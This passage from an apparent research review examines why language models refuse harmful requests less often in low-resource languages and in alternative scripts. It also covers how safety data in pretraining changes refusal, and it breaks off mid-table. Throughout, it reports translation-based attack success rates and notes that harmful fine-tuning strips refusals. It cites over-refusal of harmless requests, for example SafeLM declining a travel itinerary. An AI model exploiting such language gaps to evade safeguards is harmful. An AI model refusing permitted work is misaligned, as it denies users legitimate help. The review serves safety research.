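The scores did shift downward in low-resource languages. Suppose harmless English requests score around 2 and harmful ones around 8, and the model tends to refuse above 5. Now suppose harmless Swahili requests score around −1 and harmful ones around 4. Every harmful Swahili request still scores higher than every harmless one, so the AUC is 1, but no harmful request reaches 5 and the model refuses nothing. These numbers are invented, and a real model has no single sharp threshold, but Aziz and colleagues found this kind of downward shift in all three models.

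The two studies' measurements are compatible, because an AUC measures separation along one direction, while a silhouette score usually uses every dimension. Suppose that harmful and harmless activations differ by two standard deviations along one direction and vary only randomly, with the same standard deviation, in 100 others. The AUC along the useful direction is about 0.92. The typical distance between two requests of the same kind is about √202, or 14.21, and between requests of different kinds about √206, or 14.35. The silhouette score is therefore only about 0.01, even though the two kinds are easy to tell apart along the useful direction.

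Researchers disagree about what limits refusal. To test whether the harmfulness score is too low in low-resource languages, Aziz and colleagues raised it artificially by increasing amounts. Refusals in these languages recovered, and they took a larger increase to peak than refusals in high-resource languages, as one would expect if the score had been too low.

Failure to detect harm doesn't explain every missed refusal, though. Aziz and colleagues also built a classifier that decided from the activations whether a request was harmful, and raised the score when it was. Of the harmful requests that the models still failed to refuse, the classifier had correctly flagged 6% for Gemma, 50% for Llama and 68% for Qwen. Of all the harmful requests to Qwen in Amharic, the classifier flagged 84%, and 52% were flagged but still not refused. Either something after the harmfulness signal is also failing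 in Qwen, or raising the score is too crude a correction to trigger a refusal.

It is also unclear whether the direction detects harm itself. PolyRefuse's harmful requests come from safety benchmarks and its harmless ones from a general instruction set, so they also differ in topic and style. A model that recognizes a few alarming words in Swahili could produce a high AUC with little understanding of the request.

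### Matched requests and a break between language groups

Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, controlled for this. They paired each of 385 harmful requests with a harmless one of the same sentence structure and length, changing only the harmful phrase. They translated the pairs into 18 languages in four tiers and tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Aya-Expanse-8B, a model built for multilingual use. Besides plain translations, the benchmark includes three other ways of rewriting each request.

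Refusals fell abruptly between the second tier (Arabic, Russian, Korean and Japanese) and the third (Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi and Swahili). Llama mostly refused in 75% of second-tier combinations of language and rewriting, and in 31% of third-tier ones. Ifebi and colleagues interpret this as a threshold effect, which would fit the account of Aziz and colleagues.

Where the break falls depends partly on how one groups the languages. Llama refused all but 15% of the plain Hindi translations, which is much closer to its behaviour in the upper tiers, while Qwen and Aya failed to refuse 96% and 95% of the Swahili ones. Aya's results are also hard to reconcile, because it reportedly complied in 95% of the combinations in the lowest tier, but its average attack success rate on plain translations there was only about 35%.

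Ifebi and colleagues trained a simple classifier, or probe, on the models' activations in each language to tell the harmful request in a pair from the harmless one. The probe's AUC was at least 0.85 in the top three tiers, including languages in which the models seldom refused. Because the paired requests share their structure and length, this is better evidence than PolyRefuse's that models can detect harm and still answer.

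In the lowest tier (Yoruba, Zulu, Scottish Gaelic, Guaraní and Javanese), the harmfulness signal itself deteriorated. The probe was close to chance for Yoruba and Zulu in the later layers of all three models, and harmful and harmless requests in Guaraní hardly separated at any layer. Aziz and colleagues, by contrast, could detect harmfulness in Yoruba well above chance, perhaps partly because they used middle layers. Another possible explanation is that the models can recognize a suspicious topic in Yoruba but cannot distinguish two sentences that differ by a phrase.

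Ifebi and colleagues also measured the angle between the English harmfulness signal and the signal in each other language. It was 40 to 65 degrees even in the top tier and close to 90 degrees in the lowest, where the signals have almost nothing in common. Models refuse reliably in Spanish or German despite the large angle, so a signal can differ from the English one and still lead to refusal. Refusal depends on whether enough of the signal reaches the part of the model that triggers it.

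### Languages in which models rarely refuse

Ivanova looked beyond Yoruba by adding Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik to PolyRefuse and repeating Wang and colleagues' analysis on Qwen2.5-14B. The resource classes below come from Joshi and colleagues, who sort languages into six classes, from 0 (fewest resources) to 5 (most).

| Language | Resource class | Compliance with harmful requests | Silhouette score |
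|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5 | 4.9% | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 3 | 24.7% | 0.169 |
| Yoruba | 2 | 61.5% | 0.085 |
| Bashkir | 1 | 87.9% | 0.046 |
| Tajik | 1 | 92.0% | 0.065 |

Compliance here means only that the model did not refuse. In Belarusian, the attack success rate was 16%, so about a third of the compliant answers were not harmful. The share of harmless answers could be larger in Bashkir and Tajik, which the model presumably knows less well.

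Ivanova concluded that languages share refusal to different degrees. The Belarusian refusal direction was close to the English one and affected refusals in most of the languages tested. The Bashkir and Tajik directions had no reliable effect on any language, including their own. When Ivanova raised scores along the English direction, compliance fell to 1% in Belarusian but only to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik. Still, this more than halved compliance in Bashkir and Tajik, where the model had almost never refused, which suggests that the refusal mechanism was at least partly accessible in those languages.

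The weak Bashkir and Tajik directions may result from the gap rather than cause it. A model that hardly ever refuses in Bashkir provides few clear examples for computing a refusal direction. Ivanova also found that the English direction, taken from layer 30, was most similar to the Bashkir signal around layers 35 to 40 and to the Tajik signal around layers 20 to 25. A researcher who looked only at layer 30 would find almost no similarity between Bashkir and English and might wrongly conclude that the model had no refusal signal in Bashkir.

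Persian speakers can largely understand Tajik, but it is written in Cyrillic. Aziz and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B refused 67.0% of harmful requests in Persian, while Ivanova found that the larger Qwen2.5-14B refused only about 8% in Tajik. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different judges and Ivanova, who is not a native speaker, checked the machine translations herself. Still, it suggests that refusal in one language may carry over poorly to a closely related language in an unfamiliar script. If so, a refusal dataset may need to treat each script a language uses as a separate form.

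Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, reached the most pessimistic conclusion. They studied Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili in open models with seven or eight billion parameters. Native speakers corrected a machine translation of each harmful request and then wrote a second version that used local expressions and settings. For each language, Oppong and colleagues computed the difference between average harmful and harmless activations and asked how much of the English difference it contained:

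retained share = (r_English · r_language) / (r_English · r_English)

Here r is the difference before normalization. A value of 100% would mean that moving from harmless to harmful requests shifts the activations along the English direction as much in Hausa as in English. Across three models and four languages, eleven of the twelve values for literal translations were below 10%, and six of those were negative. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27%.

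This measure combines the signal's direction and strength, which the other studies keep separate. A language can have a low retained share because its signal points in a different direction from the English one or because its signal is weak. For Swahili in Llama, the cosine between the directions was 0.46 and the Swahili difference was 0.59 times as long as the English one, and multiplying these gives the 27%. In most of the other cases, the cosine was close to zero, so the directions were almost unrelated.

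That conflicts with Aziz and colleagues' finding that the high-resource direction could be used to detect harmfulness in Swahili and Amharic. Layer depth doesn't seem to explain the difference, at least for Qwen, since Oppong and colleagues used layer 16 and Aziz and colleagues used layer 15. The choice of requests and the use of ten languages instead of English alone are more likely reasons. A direction averaged over ten languages should capture more of what English shares with other languages and less of what is specific to English.

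Oppong and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational and name tokenization as a possible confounder. Models break Amharic in particular into many small fragments, which may distort the activations whether or not the request is harmful. Native speakers who read the answers found corrupted script, repetition and switches into other languages. Much of the failure in these models may therefore be a failure to understand. In at least one clear counterexample, Mistral answered a harmful request in fluent Swahili.

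The overall direction changed little when it was calculated from the local versions of the requests instead of the literal translations. The cosine between the two directions was at least 0.95 in every case. Some of this agreement is automatic, because both calculations subtract the same average for harmless requests. The agreement is still some evidence that cultural wording was not the main obstacle, since the literal translations fared almost as badly.

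### What each account implies for refusal data

If a model detects harm but scores it too low, it may need only a little new data in that language to learn the threshold between harmless and harmful requests. Aziz and colleagues tested this by calibrating their classifier once with examples from high-resource languages only, and once with an extra 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language. The table shows the average harm gap in the six low-resource languages, in percentage points.

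| Model | Unchanged | High-resource examples only | With 64 examples in the language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 |

Qwen and Gemma got most of their improvement without any examples in the target language. Llama improved a lot when it had such examples but got worse without them. Examples in one low-resource language often helped in another. For Gemma, they helped almost as much as examples in the language itself, but for Llama they helped much less. Covering 100 languages with 64 examples each would take 6,400 examples, which is very little text by pretraining standards.

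However, these gains came from changing the activations of finished models, and no one trained a model on the 64 examples. Ordinary training changes the whole model, and might need many more examples to produce the same effect or teach something else. Averaged over the three models, the correction raised refusals of harmful requests in the low-resource languages from 43.9% to 67.2%, still well below the 87.9% in high-resource ones. It also raised refusals of harmless requests from 9.9% to 12.7%.

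Half of the calibration examples were harmless, because a threshold has to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. Developers guided by these results should therefore include ordinary questions with answers in each language, alongside the refusals.

If a model can't distinguish harmful from harmless requests in a language, it needs enough ordinary text to learn to read that language before it is trained on refusals. Otherwise, the easiest lesson for it to learn from the refusals would be to decline anything in that language, and Qwen's refusals in Yoruba already look somewhat like this. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 50 studies and finds that most attribute poor transfer of safety training to uneven language coverage in pretraining. Some of the reviewed studies found that safety training mainly helps in languages that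 were well represented in pretraining.

This explanation is plausible, but little research has tested it directly. Studies of finished models can show that refusal is weaker in languages with less text, but those languages also have less safety data, worse translations and words split into more tokens. To isolate the effect of ordinary text, researchers would have to vary its amount in pretraining while keeping the refusal data fixed.

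Additional ordinary text is also much harder to get than 64 examples. The Tajik National Corpus contains about 58.4 million words, which Ivanova describes as relatively small for training a language model. Adding the text late may also do harm, since Lemofouet and colleagues report that fine-tuning a finished model on harmless text in a new language can weaken its existing refusals. Developers therefore have a reason to add the language during pretraining, or at least to repeat the safety training after fine-tuning.

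The right remedy depends on the model as well as the language. Gemma already refuses most harmful requests in Swahili, while Qwen seems to need help there and may need something other than a lower refusal threshold. Aziz and colleagues recommend checking whether a model represents harmfulness in a language before choosing a repair. A sensible check would first test comprehension of harmless text and then use closely matched pairs, like those in Minionese, because a model can pass the PolyRefuse test just by recognizing the topic. A model that fails on the matched pairs should first be trained on ordinary text in that language. Refusal data is more likely to work if the model passes but still answers harmful requests.

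Neither account shows that the refusals themselves belong in pretraining, since a model could presumably learn a new threshold in post-training. The best argument for starting earlier comes from languages like Bashkir, where the signal seems to exist at a different depth from the English signal. If a model saw refusals in several languages while it was still learning those languages, it might build one shared signal from the beginning. This is a guess about how representations form, and the studies of finished models can't confirm it.

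## What refusal data in pretraining has achieved so far

A few research groups have put refusals and other safety data into pretraining and measured how the resulting models behave. This gives more direct evidence than studying finished models, because the researchers chose what the corpus contained. But the models were small and almost all of the text was English. The results are therefore useful for judging whether early refusal training lasts and when it should start, but they are only indirect evidence about codes such as Base64 or low-resource languages such as Swahili.

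### Refusals that base models learn by accident

Pretraining can teach some refusal even when nobody plans it. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful requests to three base models (Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B). On average, the base models refused 48% of the requests and their chat versions refused 90%. Both kinds refused only 3% of harmless requests, so the base models were reacting to harm and not just failing to answer.

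Assistant transcripts on the web are one likely cause of refusals by base models. Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, people have posted conversations with it, including some in which it declines a request. A base model trained on such transcripts is likely to refuse when a prompt looks like the start of one.

In Qwen and Gemma, post-training seems to strengthen a refusal mechanism that the models had already learned in pretraining. Kissane and colleagues computed a refusal direction in the base and chat versions of each model. Adding either direction to a base model's activations made it refuse more, and removing the direction almost eliminated its refusals.

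Transcripts can't fully explain this, though. LLaMA 1's developers collected its web text before ChatGPT came out, yet the base model refused about half of the harmful requests. Its refusals were short and blunt, unlike those of its chat version, and removing the refusal direction did not stop them. In a follow-up test described in the comments on the post, Pythia 12B, an older model, refused 13% of harmful requests. When the prompt first described a helpful and polite assistant, Pythia refused all of them, sometimes by claiming not to understand. Assistants in ordinary human writing also turn down bad requests, so the word "assistant" may be enough to make a refusal plausible.

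Other commenters pointed to the developers' choice of data. Google filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's corpus. The corpus for Qwen2, the successor to the Qwen model in the test, included instruction data and text written by earlier Qwen models. A base model trained on such data has already had something close to post-training.

A model pretrained on recent web text is not a refusal-free control, which complicates any experiment on refusals in many forms. The gap between forms could also begin before post-training. If most transcripts on the web are in plain English, a base model may already refuse in fewer forms than it can read. Nobody seems to have checked, although doing so would only require giving base models the same requests in several languages.

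### How RefuseWeb turns harmful web text into refusals

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) made a dataset of refusal dialogues called RefuseWeb. They used it, along with other safety data, to pretrain a family of models called SafeLM.

They first scored web text for harm from 0 (suitable for everyone) to 5 (for example, violent threats or instructions for illegal acts). Two models did the scoring together, and the researchers checked them against labels from GPT-4o-mini. What happened next depended on the score:

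- Text that scored 0 stayed as it was.
- A language model rewrote text that scored 1 to 3 as a lesson for schoolchildren, in formats such as a textbook chapter, a podcast or a talk between parent and child. The lesson kept the facts and explained why the subject was sensitive.
- Text that scored 4 or 5 became a dialogue in which one speaker asks for something harmful and the other refuses. These dialogues are RefuseWeb.

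The instructions require the refusing reply to acknowledge the request without judging the person, state clearly that it can't help, explain briefly what is wrong with the request, offer a constructive alternative if there is one, and stay respectful. For example, if the source were a page of playground insults, one speaker might ask for a cruel note to a classmate. The other might decline, explain that the note would hurt the classmate, and offer to help write about the quarrel instead. Maini and colleagues also varied the speakers' names, presumably so that the model would not tie refusal to one pair of labels.

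A final step rewrote the dialogues as short, third-person educational articles. This "moral education" data keeps the reason for the refusal but drops the request and reply.

The method depends heavily on the scorer, because a harmless page with a high score becomes an example of refusing something harmless. The final pair of scorers overrated some safe text. One model that Maini and colleagues tried and rejected gave a 4 to an article about motorized sunglasses, citing self-harm and radiation. A score of 4 is also a broad category, covering strong profanity and conspiracy theories as well as detailed references to crime.

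### What the refusals added

Maini and colleagues pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different versions of the corpus, then gave them all nearly the same post-training, which included ordinary safety data. After this, all the models refused nearly every direct harmful request. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems unrelated to safety. Such fine-tuning often weakens a model's refusals, so it tests how firmly the model has learned them.

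The table gives the attack success rate on standard sets of harmful requests after the mathematics training. Each row adds something to the one above it, except the second, which replaces the raw text with its safest part.

| Pretraining data | Attack success rate | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% | |
| Only text that scored 0 | 43.8% | +5.0 |
| Plus rewritten text | 33.6% | −10.2 |
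| Plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% | −8.5 |
| Plus moral education | 20.0% | −5.1 |
| Plus harm tags and safer decoding | 8.4% | −11.6 |

Removing harmful text made the model less safe. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model never trained on harmful material can't learn how to respond to it.

The refusal dialogues cut the remaining attack success rate by a quarter. This is a substantial effect, but much smaller than that of the whole method, which lowered the rate from 38.8% to 8.4%. Refusals account for 8.5 of those 30.4 percentage points, or 28%. Including moral education, which comes from the same dialogues, raises the share to 45%. The paper credits moral education with the largest gain, but its own figures show a smaller gain from moral education than from refusals.

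The last row combines two further techniques. Harm tags are special tokens that the researchers inserted at random points in harmful pretraining text, so that the model learned to predict a tag near such text. SafeBeam is a decoding method that uses these tags while the model is writing an answer. It keeps several possible continuations, checks the model's probability that a tag comes next in each, and discards the half with the highest probabilities. If four continuations had tag probabilities of 0.30, 0.10, 0.02 and 0.01, SafeBeam would drop the first two, however fluent they were. Because SafeBeam changes how the developer runs the model, its benefit is little evidence about the effect of refusal data.

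Even the 8.5 points may not all be due to refusals. The rows above leave out the worst web pages, so the dialogues were also the model's first exposure to the subjects of those pages. Rewriting the pages as lessons without refusals might have helped too. The researchers also added the ingredients in only one order, and the refusals might have contributed more or less if they had come first.

The experiment also does not show that refusals have to be in pretraining, because no model saw the RefuseWeb dialogues only in post-training. The nearest comparison is between a model that had tags in pretraining and one that had them only in post-training. After the mathematics training, the first had an attack success rate of about 8% and the second about 30%. But the 8% matches the figure for the full method, so the first model probably also had the rewritten text and refusals, while the second had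 standard pretraining. The comparison therefore does not isolate the effect of timing.

The safety data had little effect on general ability. Across nine benchmarks, the average score was 42.8% with raw text and 42.9% with the rewritten text, refusals and moral education.

### English text and English tests

The web text in RefuseWeb comes from FineWeb, a public collection. The *FineWeb Datasheet* lists English as its only language. The rest of the corpus consists of programming questions, mathematics and synthetic educational text. The corpus probably includes some Base64 and non-English text, especially in the programming questions, but the method would not have paired it with refusals.

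In the appendices to *Safety Pretraining*, the instructions for writing the dialogues include no request for translation, encoding or altered spelling, and the phrases used to count harmful content are English. The harmful requests come from four standard English benchmarks, and the over-refusal test is also in English.

The fall from 33.6% to 25.1% is therefore evidence only about requests in plain English. SafeLM might refuse the same requests in French or leetspeak, or it might answer all of them. The experiment also does not show whether machine-translated refusals would work as well as those a model writes directly in the target language.

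Testing SafeLM on Base64 would probably tell us little, because SafeLM is about a quarter of the size of the open models that failed to read Base64 in Zhang and colleagues' tests. To test refusals in many forms at this scale, an experimenter would have to choose forms that a small model can read, or add enough harmless text in each form for the model to learn it.

### When to introduce the safety data

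*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) studied when to start adding refusals, using the SafeLM data and models of the same size. Each model was trained on 600 billion tokens. For three models, the rewritten text, refusals and other interventions began after 0%, 20% or 60% of the tokens, with only safe text before that. A fourth model was trained only on safe text throughout.

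The best starting point depended on the test and on how the model generated its answers. Ordinary sampling picks each token at random from the few most likely ones.

| Test | Safest start with ordinary sampling | Safest start with SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After post-training | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After harmless fine-tuning | About 20% | 0% |
| Under an automated attack | No clear difference | 20% or 60% |

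With ordinary sampling, the base model trained only on safe text was the least safe of the four, in line with the earlier result for filtered text. SafeBeam usually works best when the model has been trained with harm tags from the beginning, as expected, since it relies on those tags. It is less clear why introducing them later works better under attack.

Sam and colleagues suggest that a model benefits from learning general language before it is trained on safety data, and that starting too early may teach it shallow rules. If they are right, the same should hold for each code, cipher or language separately, and developers might do better to hold back Swahili refusals until the model can read Swahili. However, this extrapolates from an experiment in English that did not vary how well a model could read.

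The study also confounds timing with quantity. The model that started at 0% trained on the altered corpus for all 600 billion tokens, the 20% model for 480 billion and the 60% model for 240 billion. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that more safety data did not consistently produce safer models. That rules out the explanation that more is always better. But if safety data helps up to some amount and then starts to do harm, the 20% model could come out ahead even if timing made no difference. To separate timing from quantity, researchers would need to give every model the same number of refusals and change only when they appear.

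The differences between start times may also be partly due to chance. The error bars for ordinary sampling come from generating answers five times, so they would not capture variation between pretraining runs with the same schedule.

Starting early had some benefits apart from refusal. The 0% model scored 12.7% on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, while the 60% model scored 5.8%, perhaps because the rewritten text restores facts that the safe-only text lacks. Sam and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to tell safe text from harmful text using the models' activations. These classifiers did better the earlier the interventions began, especially when the data included harm tags. Yet with ordinary sampling the 0% model was usually not the safest. Studies of finished models found the same mismatch in low-resource languages, where a model may represent harm clearly and still answer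 a harmful request. Early exposure may improve recognition of harm more than it improves refusal.

### Safety reflections in pretraining and post-training

*Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to comparing safety data that a model sees early with safety data that it sees only later, but it uses safety reflections instead of refusals. A reflection is a short judgement, inserted into the text, on whether the preceding passage is safe.

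To prepare the corpus, they split each document into passages of up to 100 words and used a small safety classifier to judge each one. They inserted "safe" after each harmless passage and "unsafe" after each harmful one, along with the type of harm and then a marker that ends the document. A model trained on such text should learn to check its own writing at regular intervals and stop when the writing becomes harmful.

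Li and colleagues pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of English web text. They put reflections in pretraining, in post-training, in both or in neither, and then attacked the models by manipulating their input. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests from three sets.

| Where the reflections were | Harmful HEx-PHI | DirectHarm4 | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|
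| Nowhere | 64.2% | 21.2% | 35.7% |
| Pretraining only | 65.5% | 22.4% | 60.2% |
| Post-training only | 17.7% | 4.9% | 7.4% |
| Both | 7.5% | 2.9% | 1.6% |

Most of the reduction in compliance came from post-training. On the first set, reflections in post-training alone lowered compliance by 46.5 points, and adding them to pretraining lowered it by another 10.2, which more than halved the compliance that remained.

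When the reflections were used only in pretraining, they did not help against these attacks and may have done harm. The model had evidently learned something from them, since before any post-training they reduced harmful continuations on a separate test from 9.9% to 2.9%. Li and colleagues explain that the post-training data looked too different from the pretraining data for the benefit to carry over. Developers who put Swahili refusals into pretraining and then post-train only in English could run into the same problem. The risk may be smaller for refusals than for reflections, because a refusal dialogue already resembles post-training data. Including some refusals in each code, cipher and language in post-training would be an easy precaution.

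This comparison doesn't isolate timing either. The model trained on reflections in both stages had them throughout 100 billion tokens of training data, far more than post-training could supply. The advantage persisted up to four billion parameters, the largest size tested, but it may shrink in larger models, because models trained on reflections only in post-training got rapidly better at recognizing harmful text as they grew.

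Li and colleagues also give a reason why cleaning the corpus may never be enough. They invented a set of drugs and effects, and the only harmful request was to ask which drug causes a given injury. They removed every text that answered such a question but kept those that described each drug's effects. After post-training, the model refused direct harmful requests, but it still gave the correct harmful answer 30.6% of the time under attack and 43.2% of the time after harmless fine-tuning. It had inferred which drug causes each injury from the descriptions of the drugs' effects. With reflections added, the figures fell to 7.6% and 2.2%.

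A model could similarly combine what it learned about a dangerous subject in English with its ability to write Swahili. Removing harmful Swahili text from the corpus would not prevent that.

Fine-tuning can weaken the safety a model learned in pretraining. When the developer controlled how customers fine-tuned and ran the reflection model, its attack success rate was 0% after harmless fine-tuning and 7% after deliberately harmful fine-tuning. Without those controls, the rates rose to 20.75% and 79.5%. SafeLM's rate also rose above 75% after harmful fine-tuning, even with the developer's protections in place. Anyone who can download a model's weights can probably remove its refusals, whether the model learned them in pretraining or later.

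### Whether SafeLM refuses too much

The two groups report different effects on harmless requests. Maini and colleagues tested 300 harmless requests that touch on sensitive subjects and found that safety pretraining did not increase over-refusal. Sam and colleagues found that an earlier start slightly improved compliance with ordinary harmless requests, but slightly increased refusals when SafeBeam was used.

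Li and colleagues found "severe overrefusal" in SafeLM. On 300 harmless requests, it was helpful 88.66% of the time, compared with 93.67% for their standard model and 96.00% for their reflection model. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions about the form of its answer, SafeLM scored 13% and the standard model 27%. In two of their examples, SafeLM refused to write a Japan travel itinerary in a Shakespearean style without commas, and an advertisement for nappies in the JSON data format.

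The dispute is partly about what to compare. Maini and colleagues compared models with different pretraining and nearly identical post-training, which is the right way to find the effect of pretraining data. Li and colleagues compared SafeLM as released with their own standard model, which had different post-training data and a sixth as many pretraining tokens. SafeLM's extra refusals could therefore come from its post-training. The gap of five percentage points is 15 requests out of 300, about twice the standard error, so it is probably real but not severe. SafeLM's answers also beat a set of reference answers more often than the standard model's did (38% against 23%), which would be surprising if SafeLM refused far too much.

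The IFEval result is more worrying for anyone planning refusals in many forms. Both refused examples had harmless subjects but unusual style or format requirements. Two examples are too few to generalize from, but they resemble the failure in which a model learns to refuse any request that looks odd. The 300 sensitive requests in *Safety Pretraining* would not reveal this failure, because they vary in subject but not in form.

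The wording of refusals may also matter. *Safety Pretraining* includes both explicit refusals and moral education, which gives only the reasons for refusing. In the fine-tuning experiments in *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), models that learned from reasons alone wrongly refused fewer harmless requests than models that learned from refusal statements or both. This held for safety datasets of 256 to 2,048 examples. If the same is true of pretraining, developers could reduce over-refusal by including more explanations in each language and fewer stock refusal phrases.

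### A token budget for 60 languages

Since pretraining corpora are huge, a tiny share of one can hold a great many refusals. locuslab's *SafeLM-1.7B Instruct*, the public description of the model, gives its training length as 600 billion tokens. Suppose that a developer sets aside 0.1% of that for refusal dialogues in 60 languages, and that a dialogue takes 200 tokens:

dialogues per language = (0.001 × 600,000,000,000) / (60 × 200) = 50,000

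That is three million dialogues in all, and the number per language is nearly 800 times the 64 examples that Aziz and colleagues used to calibrate their correction to finished models. The number falls if the same text takes more tokens, as it does in many low-resource languages and can in encoded text. At 600 tokens a dialogue, the budget covers about 16,700 dialogues per language. If half of the dialogues are harmless requests with helpful answers, included to discourage over-refusal, the number of refusals is half as large.

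Giving each language an equal share of the dialogues, 10 million tokens, could backfire for languages with little ordinary text. A language that makes up 0.01% of the original corpus has only 60 million tokens of ordinary text, so the dialogues would be one seventh of everything the model reads in it. For a language at 0.001%, there would be more dialogue than ordinary text. If most of the dialogues were refusals, the model could easily learn to refuse people who write in that language.

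The developer could instead limit refusals to 0.1% of each language's own text. The language with 60 million tokens would then get 60,000 tokens of refusals, or 300 dialogues, and the smaller one would get 30 dialogues. So few dialogues are much less likely to distort what the model learns of the language, but they may be too few to teach it anything about refusing. Adding more ordinary text, where it exists, would allow more refusals without raising their share. Nobody knows how many refusals a model needs in a language it reads poorly. Fine-tuning a base model on different numbers of them would give a first estimate with less compute than repeating pretraining.

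## Making refusals in many languages and testing languages left out

Before a developer can add 50,000 safety dialogues in each of 60 languages to a corpus, someone has to produce them. Few safety experts speak Hausa or Latvian, so researchers usually translate English examples or have a language model write new ones. They then have to check that the examples work, ideally in languages left out of the training data as well as in those included. The main experiments of this kind, including some that started from a base model, added the refusals in post-training, so the results are only indirect evidence about refusals in a pretraining corpus.

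### Translating English safety data

The simplest method is to translate an English safety dataset. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *The Language Barrier*, tried this on Llama 2 7B, a base model from Meta. They used the translation model NLLB-1.3B to translate the English examples into four other high-resource languages and five low-resource ones (Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Urdu and Halh Mongolian), then fine-tuned Llama 2 on all ten languages together.

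Their "harmful rate" is the number of harmful answers divided by the total number of harmful answers and refusals. It excludes irrelevant answers, so it is roughly 1 − R. They report the share of relevant answers separately, which is a rough guide to C.

| Model | Harmful rate, high-resource | Harmful rate, low-resource | Relevant answers, high-resource | Relevant answers, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
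| Llama 2 base model | 77.4% | 80.4% | 33.0% | 24.8% |
| Fine-tuned on translated examples | 57.4% | 70.6% | 37.8% | 28.2% |
| Reinforcement learning on translated preferences | 66.0% | 78.0% | 33.8% | 23.6% |
| Meta's own chat version | 35.6% | 57.0% | 90.8% | 36.8% |

The translated examples cut the harmful rate by 20 percentage points in high-resource languages and by about 10 in low-resource ones. Multiplying the harmful rate by the share of relevant answers gives a rough attack success rate over all requests. This rate fell from about 26% to 22% in the high-resource languages and stayed at about 20% in the low-resource ones. In low-resource languages, the model refused more of the requests it understood but also gave relevant answers more often, and the two changes cancelled out.

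Shen and colleagues concluded that the bottleneck lies in pretraining. The base model was about equally harmful in high-resource and low-resource languages, and the gap opened only during safety training, even though every language had the same amount of safety data. Fine-tuning on one low-resource language at a time didn't help. The reward model, which picks the better of two answers during reinforcement learning, chose correctly 63.3% of the time in high-resource languages and 49.4% in low-resource ones, which is about chance. We would expect these results if Llama 2 had read too little Hausa or Igbo to learn from refusals in them.

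But we would expect much the same result if the translations were bad. NLLB-1.3B translated the training examples and the test requests, then translated the models' answers back into English for scoring. If the Kamba was garbled, the Kamba examples would be less useful than an equal number of Spanish ones.

The most direct test of the pretraining explanation gave it little support. Shen and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning on ALMA, a version of Llama 2 with extra multilingual pretraining. The harmful rate fell by 2.4 points in the low-resource languages, from 70.6% to 68.2%, and by the same amount in the high-resource ones, so the gap between the groups stayed at 13.2 points. The extra multilingual text seems to have helped both groups slightly, with no additional benefit for the low-resource languages.

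A later result suggests that Llama 2's pretraining was less of an obstacle than it seemed. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied a different post-training method to the chat version of Llama 2 7B. Attacks in ten languages then succeeded 2.48% of the time on average, even with invalid answers counted as successes. Three of the languages (Bengali, Swahili and Javanese) were low-resource, and the overall average implies that those three averaged at most 8.3%. Weak results from one kind of post-training are therefore poor evidence that only pretraining can help. The new result doesn't refute Shen and colleagues for Kamba, because the two studies used different low-resource languages and the chat version already refused in English.

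### Turning one request into many with templates

Another obstacle to translation is that a well-behaved language model often refuses to translate harmful requests. Neuwinger and colleagues avoided this problem when they built MSafeTemp, a dataset of harmful and harmless requests in up to 60 languages. They removed the words that make a request harmful, translated the rest, and then put harmful words back.

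Suppose a developer wants a model to refuse to help users prank their brothers, as a harmless stand-in for harmful requests. The table shows one such request translated into French.

| Step | Text |
|---|---|
| Original request | How can I hide my brother's football boots before his cup final? |
| Template | How can I hide my brother's ITEM before EVENT? |
| Translated template | Comment cacher ITEM de mon frère avant EVENT ? |
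| Harmful version | Comment cacher les chaussures de foot de mon frère avant sa finale ? |
| Local version | Comment cacher les boules de pétanque de mon frère avant son tournoi ? |
| Harmless twin | Comment cacher le cadeau d'anniversaire de mon frère avant sa fête ? |

A language model, Gemma-4-31B, finds the words that make an English request harmful and replaces them with labelled slots to create a template. A second model, GPT-OSS-120B, checks that the template still makes sense. Gemma then translates the template, which no longer contains anything to refuse, and the second model checks the language, the translation quality and the position of the slots. Gemma also writes two paraphrases of each template. With five sets of fillers for each of the three wordings, one English request can produce up to 15 harmful versions in each language.

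The local version replaces a general filler with one specific to the culture. For this, Neuwinger and colleagues had Gemma write a "cultural card" for each language, listing relevant groups, organizations, events and institutions. The harmless twin keeps the sentence and changes only the fillers. To pass the final check, a harmful version must still be harmful, fluent and coherent and keep the original frame, while a harmless version must be safe without losing its meaning.

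The English requests came from two sources. WildGuardMix, a collection that includes many elaborate adversarial prompts, provided 2,000 requests for training and 500 for testing, all of which were expanded into 44 languages. HarmBench, a standard test of direct harmful requests, provided 200 more, which were expanded into 60 languages and used only for testing. The training data contained no version of any test request.

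In 11 languages, speakers with safety expertise rated the requests 4.43 out of 5 for naturalness and agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels. They agreed much less often with the "harmless" labels, so the over-refusal rates below are probably too high. Each language had only one or two raters, so the translations in some languages could still be poor.

### Open models in English and in translation

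Neuwinger and colleagues then tested open models on these requests. The table gives attack success rates in English and averaged over translations. The last column shows over-refusal on HarmBench, then on WildGuardMix.

| Model | HarmBench, English | HarmBench, translated | WildGuardMix, English | WildGuardMix, translated | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
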